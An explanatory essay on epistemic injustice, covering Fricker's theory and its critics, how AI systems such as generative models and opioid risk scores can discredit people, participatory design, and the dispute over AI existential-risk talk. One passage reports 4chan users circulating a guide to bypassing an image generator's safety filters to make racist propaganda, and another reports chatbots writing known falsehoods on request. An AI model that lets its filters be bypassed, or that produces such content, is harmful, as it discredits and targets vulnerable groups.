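# Epistemic injustice and the charge that talk of AI existential risk silences affected groups

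## What it means to wrong someone as a knower

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone as a knower, a person who has knowledge, shares it and uses it to make sense of her own life. A jury commits it when it disbelieves a witness because of his race. Most people now discuss the idea in the form the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave it in *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). The theory matters here because scholars of AI ethics use it to describe harms that AI systems do, and because critics say that talk of human extinction from AI silences the people whom present systems already harm.

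Earlier writers had recognized much of what Fricker described. In *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, Clanchy (2023) points to Anna Julia Cooper, who in 1892 blamed white men's dominance of intellectual life for inaccurate and unfair accounts of Black women's condition. Clanchy also cites Patricia Hill Collins's concept of "controlling images", stereotypes that make racism and poverty look natural. Fricker distinguished two kinds of epistemic injustice and defined each precisely enough that others could identify where the definition fails.

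### Testimonial injustice

Listeners have to decide how far to trust a speaker, usually in an instant, and stereotypes help them do so. Most people, for example, take a family doctor's word on a rash. Fricker accepts the use of reliable stereotypes. She holds that a hearer must give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence that he is telling the truth supports. A speaker who receives less than this suffers a credibility deficit. Testimonial injustice, in its central form, is a credibility deficit caused by the hearer's identity prejudice, meaning prejudice against people of the speaker's race, sex, class or other social identity.

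Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man, Tom Robinson, is tried for the rape of a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, which Robinson could not have done because his left arm has been useless since a boyhood accident with machinery. But when the prosecutor asks why he so often did odd jobs for her without pay, Robinson answers honestly that he felt sorry for her. In that courtroom, a Black man who pities a white woman seems to claim a position above her, and the all-white jury loses whatever trust it had begun to feel in him. The prosecutor also treats his running from the house as a sign of guilt, and the jury convicts him.

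Fricker insists that the jurors really find Robinson guilty, because prejudice has shaped how they perceive him as a speaker, rather than convicting him while privately thinking him innocent. They both miss a truth that the evidence put in front of them and do a man a terrible wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* distinguishes primary from secondary harms. The primary harm is the insult to a person's capacity to give knowledge to others, which Fricker takes to be essential to human worth. Secondary harms follow from it, such as a conviction, a lost promotion, or a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement that can end in giving up on inquiry. Hearers lose as well, because prejudice stops the flow of evidence, doubts and critical ideas as well as knowledge, as Fricker (2016) observes in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*.

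Many credibility deficits involve no injustice. In one of Fricker's examples, an ethicist looks up online a man she is talking to, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he attacks a theory in her specialism, she discounts what he says. He is in fact also an ethicist, employed in a medical department. She has underrated him through bad luck, and Fricker denies that she has done him a testimonial injustice. This would still be true if her search had been hopelessly careless, because the carelessness would be a fault in her as an inquirer but would not demean him. Fricker admits that this is largely a matter of terminology and that others may prefer to speak of a weak form of injustice.

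An error becomes a prejudice, roughly, when the person who holds it resists evidence against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case of Solomon, a boy who grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor abstract thinkers and sees nothing there to contradict this. If he keeps the belief at university, where he studies beside very capable women, it becomes a prejudice.

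Deliberate discrediting falls outside the definition too. In *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Ripley exploits the sexism of Dickie's father to get him to dismiss her suspicion as female intuition. In *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2017) attributes the testimonial injustice to the father alone, because he misjudges Marge, while Ripley knows that she is right. Fricker considers Ripley's manipulation a different wrong that should have a different name. She adds that someone may still be at fault for an unintended injustice, since she assumes that prejudiced thinking is almost always culpable to some degree.

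Fricker also distinguishes incidental from systematic cases. Suppose the referees of a science journal have a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method. Researchers who use it suffer a testimonial injustice, perhaps one that wrecks a career, but the prejudice does not affect how they are treated in court or in the housing market. Fricker calls Robinson's case systematic because racial prejudice affected every part of his life, including work, law and sex. She focuses on systematic cases because she is interested in social justice, but she does not call incidental ones trivial. An incidental injustice can ruin a life if people repeat it often enough.

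Some cases have no identifiable hearer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines an official list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated for years, so courts keep calling the same older white men. Other experts are never asked to testify, so nobody has the chance to disbelieve them. Fricker accepts this as a structural form of testimonial injustice and calls it pre-emptive.

### Hermeneutical injustice

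The second kind, hermeneutical injustice, concerns being understood, while the first concerned being believed. "Hermeneutical" means related to interpretation. Fricker first worked out the idea in the article *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006), and her standard example is a real person, Carmita Wood.

In Clanchy's account, Wood, a Black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. A promotion five years later brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, failed to get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The state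 refused her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group, where every woman present had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, and when they needed a term for the advertisement, someone proposed "sexual harassment".

Wood suffered two injustices. She was harassed, and she had no shared concept with which to explain the harassment to the official who controlled her benefits. The second is a hermeneutical injustice, in which someone cannot understand or communicate an important experience because their group was shut out of making the shared concepts for it. Fricker calls this exclusion hermeneutical marginalisation, and it is what makes the problem an injustice rather than a misfortune. Women had had little part in the professions and institutions that settle what things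 mean, so a common experience of theirs had no name. The professor also lacked the concept, and Fricker grants that he therefore did not understand the meaning of his own conduct. But he benefited from the gap, and Wood lost her income because of it.

Fricker originally described Wood as confused even in her own mind. Several critics doubt this, as Clanchy notes, because a woman with no idea what had happened to her would hardly have sought out a feminist group. Wood's encounter with the benefits office is a safer example, and it is enough for the definition.

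Nobody in this story kept the concept from Wood, which is why Fricker says that hermeneutical injustice has no individual perpetrator. In *An Interview with Miranda Fricker* (Dieleman 2012), she says that one person inflicts testimonial injustice on another, whereas hermeneutical injustice is structural. The official might have listened with patience and goodwill and still not understood, so Fricker does not think good manners would solve the problem. An attentive hearer can lessen it by allowing that a halting speaker may lack words through no fault of her own, but only greater social equality would stop new conceptual gaps from opening. Clanchy proposes a more material remedy, a generous universal basic income, which would have meant that Wood did not need the official to understand her.

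The philosopher José Medina, whose work recurs in the later debate, objects that individuals are complicit in such gaps when they listen badly. Fricker agrees that these listeners do wrong, but replies that someone to blame for part of a larger injustice is the perpetrator of only that part.

### Unfair shares of knowledge

Fricker first defined epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone as a knower, a definition that covers more than testimonial and hermeneutical injustice. The philosopher David Coady pointed out that people can also get less than their fair share of epistemic goods such as education, information or expert advice. Fricker accepted this and now calls the first two kinds *discriminatory* epistemic injustice and Coady's kind *distributive* epistemic injustice, though she allows that most real cases have something of both. For example, children in a village without a school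 suffer distributive injustice even if no one thinks they are stupid.

She still wants to define the discriminatory kind of epistemic injustice narrowly. She argues that the concept will stop being useful if it grows to include every unfair manipulation and every rigged system of information, and that those other wrongs deserve their own names.

### Corrections to Fricker

One dispute concerns credibility excess, which is being believed more than one's evidence and competence warrant. Fricker holds that it does not, in itself, wrong the person who receives it. She also doesn't think anyone else can complain of an unfair share, since credibility, unlike health care, is not generally scarce. Her one exception is a man from a ruling elite whom everybody flatters until he becomes dogmatic and impervious to criticism. She thinks years of such flattery may wrong him as a knower.

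Medina argued in 2011 that Fricker looks for the victim in the wrong place. He says that judgements of credibility are comparative, and that trusting some speakers too much helps sustain distrust of others. The jurors disbelieve Robinson partly because they trust the Ewells too much. Fricker's own chapter gives him some support, because she calls the trial a zero-sum contest between a Black man's word and a white girl's. Her point that credibility is not scarce seems right when speakers do not contradict one another, since a hearer can believe ten of them as easily as one. It seems much weaker in a trial, or when speakers compete for a place on Anderson's list. Even so, Medina's correction requires someone who is given too little credibility, and showing that one speaker has too much does not identify that person.

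A second set of corrections concerns silencing. Emerick, in *The Violence of Silencing*, uses the word broadly, for any act that prevents someone from communicating. Kristie Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, is more exact. She argues that speakers depend on their hearers because nobody can testify successfully to an audience that will not or cannot take the testimony in. The silencing she studies happens when hearers fail to take testimony in because of "pernicious ignorance", a settled ignorance that does harm. It takes two forms, and The Feminist Wire quotes the definitions of both in an interview with her. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as a knower, which is close to what Fricker described. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her own testimony to what the audience has shown it can handle.

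Testimonial smothering is the real addition, because it leaves a prejudiced hearer no statement to misjudge. In *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts*, Warman (2021) applies the concept to patients who do not tell doctors or nurses about violence at home, and gives three conditions for it. Misunderstanding must be likely to have serious consequences for the speaker, the audience must already have shown itself incompetent with such testimony, and that incompetence must come from pernicious ignorance for which the audience is not to blame.

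Conditions like these matter because people also keep quiet by choice, so silence alone is poor evidence that someone has been wronged. Fricker cites the novelist Alice Walker, whose parents in the segregated South taught their children to regard white people much as they regarded the weather, and saw no point in explaining this to white people.

Gaile Pohlhaus corrects Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012). She argues that Fricker's reading of Robinson's trial overlooks the fact that marginalised people often have good concepts for their experience, which dominant groups refuse to learn or use. She calls this refusal willful hermeneutical ignorance. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* quotes her as saying that the resources they refuse include not only vocabulary but also procedures for approaching the world and standards for judging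 accounts of experience. Kim Q. Hall, in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus 2017), finds the same refusal in some responses to queer criticism of binary ideas of identity.

Fricker replies that her account always allowed for concepts that work well inside a group but fail outside it. The children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain, for instance, saw themselves as citizens, while white Britain was debating whether to "accept" them. She also agrees that a hearer who resists such a concept out of self-interest is to blame. But she denies that all motivated ignorance is hermeneutical injustice. British war films left out the Black soldiers who had fought, yet viewers had the concepts to understand that those soldiers existed. She classes this failure of belief and attention as what the philosopher Charles Mills called white ignorance.

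Dotson's more basic objection is that Fricker writes as if a society had one common stock of concepts. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, takes up this criticism and uses "hermeneutical dissent" for cases where a marginalised group has developed its own concepts. A hearer can then choose which concepts to use. In *A Cautionary Tale* (2012), Dotson uses "contributory injustice" for the harm to a person's ability to contribute knowledge when a hearer keeps using inadequate concepts although better ones are available. The inadequate concepts are structural, but the hearer is the one who keeps using them, so contributory injustice has a perpetrator, unlike Fricker's hermeneutical injustice.

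In 2014 Dotson placed these wrongs in a broader category, epistemic oppression, which is persistent exclusion that hinders a group from contributing to shared knowledge. She sorts the exclusions by what it would take to end them. Some would end if hearers applied their existing standards fairly, as the Maycomb jury could have done. Others require new concepts. The hardest to end arise because a community's whole way of inquiring is inadequate, and its members would have to use that same way of inquiring to find this out. In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain makes a related charge against Fricker, that her account of hermeneutical injustice hides the role of structural oppression and handles overlapping oppressions with concepts made for one at a time. Fricker does attribute Wood's difficulty to the marginalisation of women, although Wood was also Black and poor.

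### What a charge of epistemic injustice has to establish

Given these disputes, anyone who brings such a charge needs to say who suffers the wrong, and as a member of which group. They also need to say who or what inflicts it. It could be a hearer who misjudges the speaker, a hearer who will not use an available concept, or an arrangement that no one in particular maintains, like the old witness list. An accusation against named people can fail on this second point even though the injustice is real.

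A person is wronged as a knower through prejudice or exclusion. On Fricker's account, honest error does not count, and neither does a low opinion of a speaker that the evidence supports. The person, or the wider community, may lose credibility, the means of making an experience understood, the chance to add to shared knowledge, or a fair share of education or information.

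## How AI systems can wrong people as knowers, and inclusion as a remedy

AI systems now mediate many of the kinds of exchange between speakers and hearers that Fricker wrote about. They rank what people post, answer questions about social groups, and score patients and prisoners for officials who must decide whom to believe. The charge that such systems cause epistemic injustice concerns their effects on people and does not depend on whether anyone discusses human extinction.

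Most early work on the subject dealt with software that classifies people. In one case, officials denied a prisoner parole because of a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend. The prisoner gave them evidence against the decision but stayed in prison. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends the analysis to models that produce text and images, and describes four kinds of injustice, two testimonial and two hermeneutical.

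### Four kinds of injustice in generative AI

In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudiced claims from its training data and so discredits the people those claims concern. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 known falsehoods, and it did so for 80. Two months later, GPT-4 did so for all 100. One of the falsehoods was that victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting and their families were paid actors. Kay and colleagues say this kind of injustice requires a credibility excess for the algorithm, because readers would have to believe the machine over the parents. They acknowledge that the test only simulated misinformation. It showed what two 2023 models would write on request, but not whether any parent lost credibility as a result.

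Manipulative testimonial injustice is deliberate. Users of the message board 4chan circulated a guide to bypassing the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and investigators at Bellingcat used the same method to produce racist, antisemitic and Islamophobic propaganda. People can also dismiss real evidence as fake, as a candidate for Congress in Missouri did by calling the video of George Floyd's murder a deepfake. Kay and colleagues differ from Fricker in counting the manipulation itself as testimonial injustice. On her view, the 4chan users resemble Tom Ripley, and the testimonial injustice comes later, when someone who has absorbed the propaganda disbelieves a Muslim or Jewish speaker.

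The third kind, generative hermeneutical ignorance, occurs when a model misrepresents a group because it lacks cultural understanding of that group. The example is a set of made-up group selfies by a time traveller, produced with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors grin in the modern American manner, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside Aztec warriors. The example rests on one blogger's reading of one slideshow, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common the problem is.

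Hermeneutical access injustice occurs when people get worse information, or none, because of who they are. For instance, African American users of voice-controlled devices had trouble operating them unless they changed how they spoke. Kay and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes. It gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower figures in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes. It is less obvious who suffers the injustice in this second example, because the people who received the low figures were readers of Turkish and Hebrew. Kay and colleagues reply that low counts discredit those who protest against the killing, but that is a testimonial harm, which is different from being denied information.

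### Knowledge that is rare in the data

*Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* (Miragoli 2024) offers a single explanation for many such failures. Machine-learning systems find patterns by their frequency, so they handle common requests well and unusual ones badly. Miragoli calls the tendency to treat information as relevant only because it is statistically dominant "epistemic conformism". He grants that it can do good, by burying neo-Nazi claims, or harm, by burying climate scientists' findings. It becomes oppressive when the data come mostly from dominant groups. He cites surveys in which men made up 67% of American Reddit users, and women and girls no more than 15% of Wikipedia's contributors.

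Miragoli works out the consequences through two invented cases. In the first, Irina, a girl who has begun to have feelings for other girls, searches Google to understand them and finds mostly heterosexual and sexualised material. Miragoli calls this *zetetic injustice*, from a word for inquiry, because the system obstructs her as someone seeking knowledge. In the second, Negasi, an Ethiopian asylum seeker in Germany, tells the truth and has the right credentials, but an automated system that has absorbed prejudices about Black people rejects him. Miragoli calls this *testimonial spurning*, because Negasi's words should have secured him asylum and did not.

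A person can suffer zetetic injustice whatever their inquiry would have found. Miragoli compares Irina to a botany student whose committee turns down a thesis on Indigenous harvesters' knowledge of sweetgrass because it contradicts the scientific consensus. The harvesters turn out to be right, but he thinks the committee would have wronged the student even if the harvesters had been mistaken. This makes the concept hard to limit. Committees and search engines have to steer people away from some questions, so an account of the injustice needs a criterion for which refusals are unfair.

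*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) arranges these proposals in one scheme. It places testimonial spurning and the first two of Kay and colleagues' kinds under testimonial injustice, their other two under hermeneutical injustice, and zetetic injustice in its own class. The scheme also covers wrongs in the making of AI, such as failing to credit people in poorer countries who label data and correct a model's answers. Mollema adds one new kind, *generative hermeneutical erasure*, in which AI systems gradually displace a culture's own ways of making sense of experience.

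Mollema's example comes from the Akan people of West Africa, for whom *okra* is what gives life to the body. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, along with three similar questions, and no answer used an Akan concept. He accepts that a chatbot can define such words when asked, but objects that it never reasons with them by default. Four questions to one chatbot are enough to illustrate a default, but not to show erasure, which is a change over time. That would require evidence that Akan speakers use these concepts less because of AI.

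*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) gives better figures on how little text many languages contribute to training data. It compares the strength of 7,613 living languages in daily life with their presence online, measured by web pages, Wikipedia articles, datasets, models and archives. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and very little digital content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal. The paper classes about 2,000 languages, or 27%, as "Invisible Giants", which are strong offline and weak online. Many are spoken in formerly colonised regions.

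Khanna and Li describe the Giants as languages with millions of speakers, but their method does not guarantee this, because it includes any language above the median for vitality and below the median for online presence. Their results show a shortage of data, and they infer from this that models will serve these speakers badly, but they did not test any models.

### A risk score against a patient's word

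The most fully argued case concerns pain medicine. American states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, known as prescription drug monitoring programmes. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, turns these records into scores that estimate a patient's risk of harm from opioids, and more than 20 states have built it into their programmes. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) begins with Kathryn, whom a hospital discharged in July 2020 while she was still seriously unwell. Her doctor told her that she seemed unaware of how high some of her risk scores were, and pharmacies then refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference.

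Pozzi's argument starts from the difficulty of verifying pain. If an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor hardly needs to judge the patient's honesty. But with chronic pain, the patient's word may be the only evidence, so the doctor looks for signs of whether to believe the patient, which Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become such a marker. She cites a study in which clinicians said that a worrying profile led them to refuse opioids to new patients unless the condition was acute and verifiable.

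She then argues that the score does not deserve this role. It applies a correlation found in a population to an individual whose circumstances may be quite different, and neither doctor nor patient can see how it weighs the evidence. Some of the information behind it may also reflect older injustices. Pozzi's example is criminal history, which counts against racial minorities because the police watch them more closely. She objects to disbelief that rests on a bad reason, but does not ask doctors to believe every patient.

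Pozzi also does not blame the individual doctor. Thirteen states required clinicians to consult the databases, and doctors whom the authorities label as overprescribers risk legal action. If one prejudiced doctor dismisses a patient, a colleague may notice and correct it, but the same score follows the patient to every hospital and pharmacy, where nobody the patient meets has the power to correct it. In her companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), Pozzi argues that the system is also a source of hermeneutical injustice, through what she calls "automated hermeneutical appropriation". The software in effect determines what counts as addiction, and people lose their part in deciding it.

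In *Privilege Under Review*, a reply in *Philosophy of Medicine*, Hummel (2026) objects that scholars often assume the injustice they ought to demonstrate. Doctors do tend to trust automated advice too much, but this tendency is not a prejudice against anyone's identity. A speaker must also have relevant knowledge for disbelief to wrong her as a knower. In an example Hummel borrows from the philosopher Morten Byskov, airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but a pilot who ignores their advice on flying does them no injustice.

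Hummel therefore wants critics to compare the system with whatever it replaces. Patients and doctors may be poor judges of addiction risk. If a score were much more accurate and led to better care, relying on it might involve no epistemic injustice, or an injustice that other goods outweigh. He separates this question from the prior question of who decides what problem the tool should solve. For instance, a monitoring programme might cut prescriptions until cutting them becomes the aim of treatment. Patients' experience may be indispensable for choosing the problem, even if they predict their own risk badly.

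Hummel agrees with Pozzi about NarxCare itself. He cites a validation study of one of its component scores, in which the patients it wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. But he bases this verdict on inaccuracy and its unequal burden, without showing that any doctor or designer was prejudiced. That is hard to reconcile with his demand for evidence of prejudice, and it suggests that the demand is too strict for institutions.

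NarxCare is widely used, but there is little evidence on its accuracy. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* notes that few such systems have been validated. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild NarxCare's overdose score from technical documentation that Bamboo Health released in 2023. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome. Their versions had a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32, compared with the 0.75 the company reported.

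Wang and colleagues did not test the product directly. The company had trained its model on overdose deaths, whereas the researchers had to predict addiction treatment in one dataset and opioid-related diagnoses in another. They list doses, prescribers and pharmacies as inputs and do not mention criminal history, which weakens that part of Pozzi's argument unless the company uses information it has not disclosed. Neither their study nor the earlier validation compared the score with a doctor's unaided judgement, so the comparison Hummel asks for has yet to be made.

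### Whether software without prejudice can commit the injustice

Fricker's central definition requires a prejudiced hearer. Mollema thinks AI systems have enough agency to fill the hearer's role, because they process information for purposes such as inquiry, though he denies that they understand any of it. Miragoli revises the prejudice requirement, treating prejudice more as a structural flaw in the sources people rely on than as an attitude. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, stay closer to Fricker. They measure the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility she receives, but count it as injustice only if it is systematic and structured by identity prejudice.

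The work of Quaresmini and colleagues also bears on Medina's dispute with Fricker over credibility excess. Attention on a ranked feed is scarce, whether or not credibility is, so a system that promotes one user without good reason pushes another down.

In Negasi's case, the software can naturally be said to transmit an injustice, since human prejudice entered the data and came out as a rejection. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that is harder to describe this way. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic played a guessing game with two urns, one containing mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model was shown one chip and then received another participant's report about a second. It had to estimate the reporter's reliability on a scale where 1 means always right and 0.5 means worthless. Reports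 were true 80% of the time, though the model was not told this. Across 6,600 sessions, only the description of the reporter varied.

Models often entered 0.5 instead of assessing the reporter, which discards the report. In the configuration with the widest gap, this happened in 46% of sessions where the prompt described the reporter as Black and 9% where it described the reporter as white. Their outputs gave impartiality as the reason. When the models did make an assessment, they rated Black reporters as slightly more credible than white ones, so an audit of those sessions alone would have missed the problem.

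Arnold and colleagues calculate the loss in average trust by multiplying the share of sessions in which the model declines by the amount its usual trust exceeds 0.5. If the model gives 0.8 to everyone it assesses, declining 46% of the time lowers average trust in a reporter by 0.138, and declining 9% of the time lowers it by 0.027. Telling models to ignore the description made them decline most reporters, including those with no description. Scoring the models' trust against the truth over twelve rounds worked better, and brought the racial gap below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations.

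Arnold and colleagues attribute this to training meant to prevent prejudice. If they are right, a Black speaker could lose credibility because of a racial label even though nobody involved thinks badly of Black people. Fricker's central definition does not cover that situation, which is closer to Anderson's example of an outdated list of expert witnesses, the structural case that Fricker accepts. On this reading, software can produce the injustice without being prejudiced, and the developers and institutions that could have checked its effects are responsible. The experiment wronged nobody because its reporters were fictional, but a hiring or content-moderation tool that behaved the same way would wrong real people.

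### Participation and its limits

If people suffer because they had no say in how a system sorts and judges them, an obvious remedy is to give them one. Participatory AI involves the people affected by a system in decisions about its design, use or governance. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, defends it on hermeneutical grounds. She argues that every system reflects somebody's view of the world, so developers should bring in more perspectives, which those affected can then contest, instead of trying to remove bias. A tool for treating trauma, for example, should draw on what former child soldiers know.

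Participation can give people very different amounts of power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. Designers who only consult people ask for their preferences, then decide for themselves what to do with them, whereas participants who own a project can decide whether to build the system at all. Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects, interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that most current practice is consultation. Consultation would have done little for Kathryn, who needed someone with the power to overrule a score.

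The best-known large exercise is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic condensed the results into a set of principles, trained a model on them and compared it with one trained on principles the company had written. The model based on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In August 2025 OpenAI published a similar exercise, *Collective Alignment*, which compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result.

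In both cases the company kept the final decision. Anthropic's sample was also meant to represent the American public rather than the people whom AI harms most, so it would include no data workers in Kenya. Even an American group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in a sample of 1,000, and the other 990 could outvote them on every question.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a firm involves people to make a project look legitimate but gives them little influence. They point out that much participation is unpaid or badly paid work, as when users label images to prove they are human. Such consultation could add to the epistemic injustice, because it takes people's knowledge without treating them as entitled to a say.

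Participation is harder to arrange for general-purpose models. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that participation works when people can discuss a specific use in a specific setting, and that developers design these models to have neither. No community can meaningfully shape a product meant to suit everyone. Suresh and colleagues propose moving participation closer to the point of use, for example by letting patients and clinicians set rules for a model's role in care. This seems right for a tool like NarxCare, but the developer would still control the underlying model, including whether to add the languages missing from its data.

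In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Schooling, money and connections have usually helped that person get into the room, so deference can give authority to a group's elite while its worst-off members remain excluded. Deference can also excuse everyone else from working on the problem.

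Táíwò illustrates the alternative with Flint, Michigan, which Kay and colleagues use as an example of testimonial injustice. Officials there dismissed residents' complaints about foul, discoloured tap water until researchers found alarming levels of lead. Táíwò emphasises that the residents had worked with scientists who could test the water, and that they ultimately needed clean water. For patients with high risk scores, the equivalent would be access to the data and to statisticians who could test the score, as well as seats on an advisory panel, whose meetings only the healthier patients might manage to attend.

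## Who is believed about AI risk, and who sets the agenda

The injustices discussed so far come from AI systems themselves, but the charge against talk of existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is about the people who argue over AI. Critics say that journalists and governments believe the wrong experts about AI's dangers and leave affected groups out when deciding which dangers to work on.

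### Hinton's remark about Gebru

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google and began warning that machines might take control from people. Korn reports in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* that Hinton told CNN he wanted to "blow the whistle". In the same interview he discussed Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whom Google had fired in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people. He said her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than humans and taking over. He also said that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

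Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, organised Google staff against a military contract before leaving the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and are existential for them. She took Hinton to mean that these harms were not existential for him. She also said that the people who raised the earliest and best-grounded concerns were mostly women, particularly women of colour, and that the public paid attention only when the field's "father" criticised it. In *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, called it a privilege to skip over discrimination,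 hate speech and nonconsensual pornography and "worry about something farther off".

Hinton's remark does not fit Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice. He was comparing two dangers, and did not suggest that Gebru was wrong about the one she described or unqualified to judge it. Someone who accepted her research could still think a machine takeover would be worse, since it would also happen to the people she writes about. If Whittaker is right that the takeover is largely made up, Hinton has misjudged its probability. He might also have underrated present harms because of who suffers them, but that would mean he cared too little about those people, not that he disbelieved Gebru, and one sentence on television is poor evidence for it.

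Part of the quarrel is over the word "existential", which Hinton used for threats to humanity as a whole and Whittaker used for threats to a person's life or livelihood. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, used it in Whittaker's sense that November. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) quotes her asking about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?"

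Whittaker's point about the audience is stronger. If newsrooms and ministers gave Hinton more credibility than his evidence warranted, and Gebru less than hers did, because of who they were, that would be testimonial injustice even if Hinton had never mentioned her. It would fit Medina's view that credibility is comparative, and the speaker who lost credibility would be identifiable. But there were other reasons why Hinton made news. He had shared the Turing Prize, the top award in computer science, he was criticising his life's work, and ChatGPT had just made AI a subject of general interest. Gebru was well known too, since *Time* had named her one of its 100 most influential people in 2022. Whittaker doesn't compare how audiences receive the same warning from different speakers, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

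Google's treatment of Gebru looks like a better candidate. But Whittaker says that she herself had to leave because she had threatened the company's money. An employer that suppresses a finding because it would be expensive resembles Ripley, who knows that Marge is right. Such suppression may also silence other staff, as Whittaker says, by showing them what happens to people who speak. This is a serious wrong, but talk of existential risk did not cause it, since Google fired Gebru more than two years before Hinton's warning.

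People can also believe in existential risk without playing down present harms. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the prize with Hinton, told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton and that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious. Bengio had been warning about biased data and lost jobs for years. Some people in the industry dismiss the risk of extinction altogether. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called such talk harmful to practical policy.

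### Invitations to the summits

Two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, more than 100 organisations published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

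The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most. They called it a closed event, too concerned with speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm were workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants unfairly profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. They demanded "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, at the summit and in the work that followed. They argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and did not ask the government to ignore the latter.

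This charge is harder to answer than the one against Hinton because it does not depend on anyone's prejudice. It resembles Anderson's outdated list of expert witnesses. The people the government did not invite also had something relevant to report. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group, whom Cantwell-Corn quotes in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

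The government said it kept the scope narrow because existing international and domestic processes were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and unemployment, so the summit could concentrate on misuse and loss of control of the most capable models. On that topic, a worker dismissed by an algorithm is like Hummel's airline passengers. She has no special knowledge of whether a future model could escape human control, so leaving her out of that discussion need not wrong her as a knower. But Hummel also distinguishes solving a problem from choosing which problem to solve, and the signatories were objecting to the choice. The companies that build the models attended, so having a stake in the outcome evidently did not disqualify a participant.

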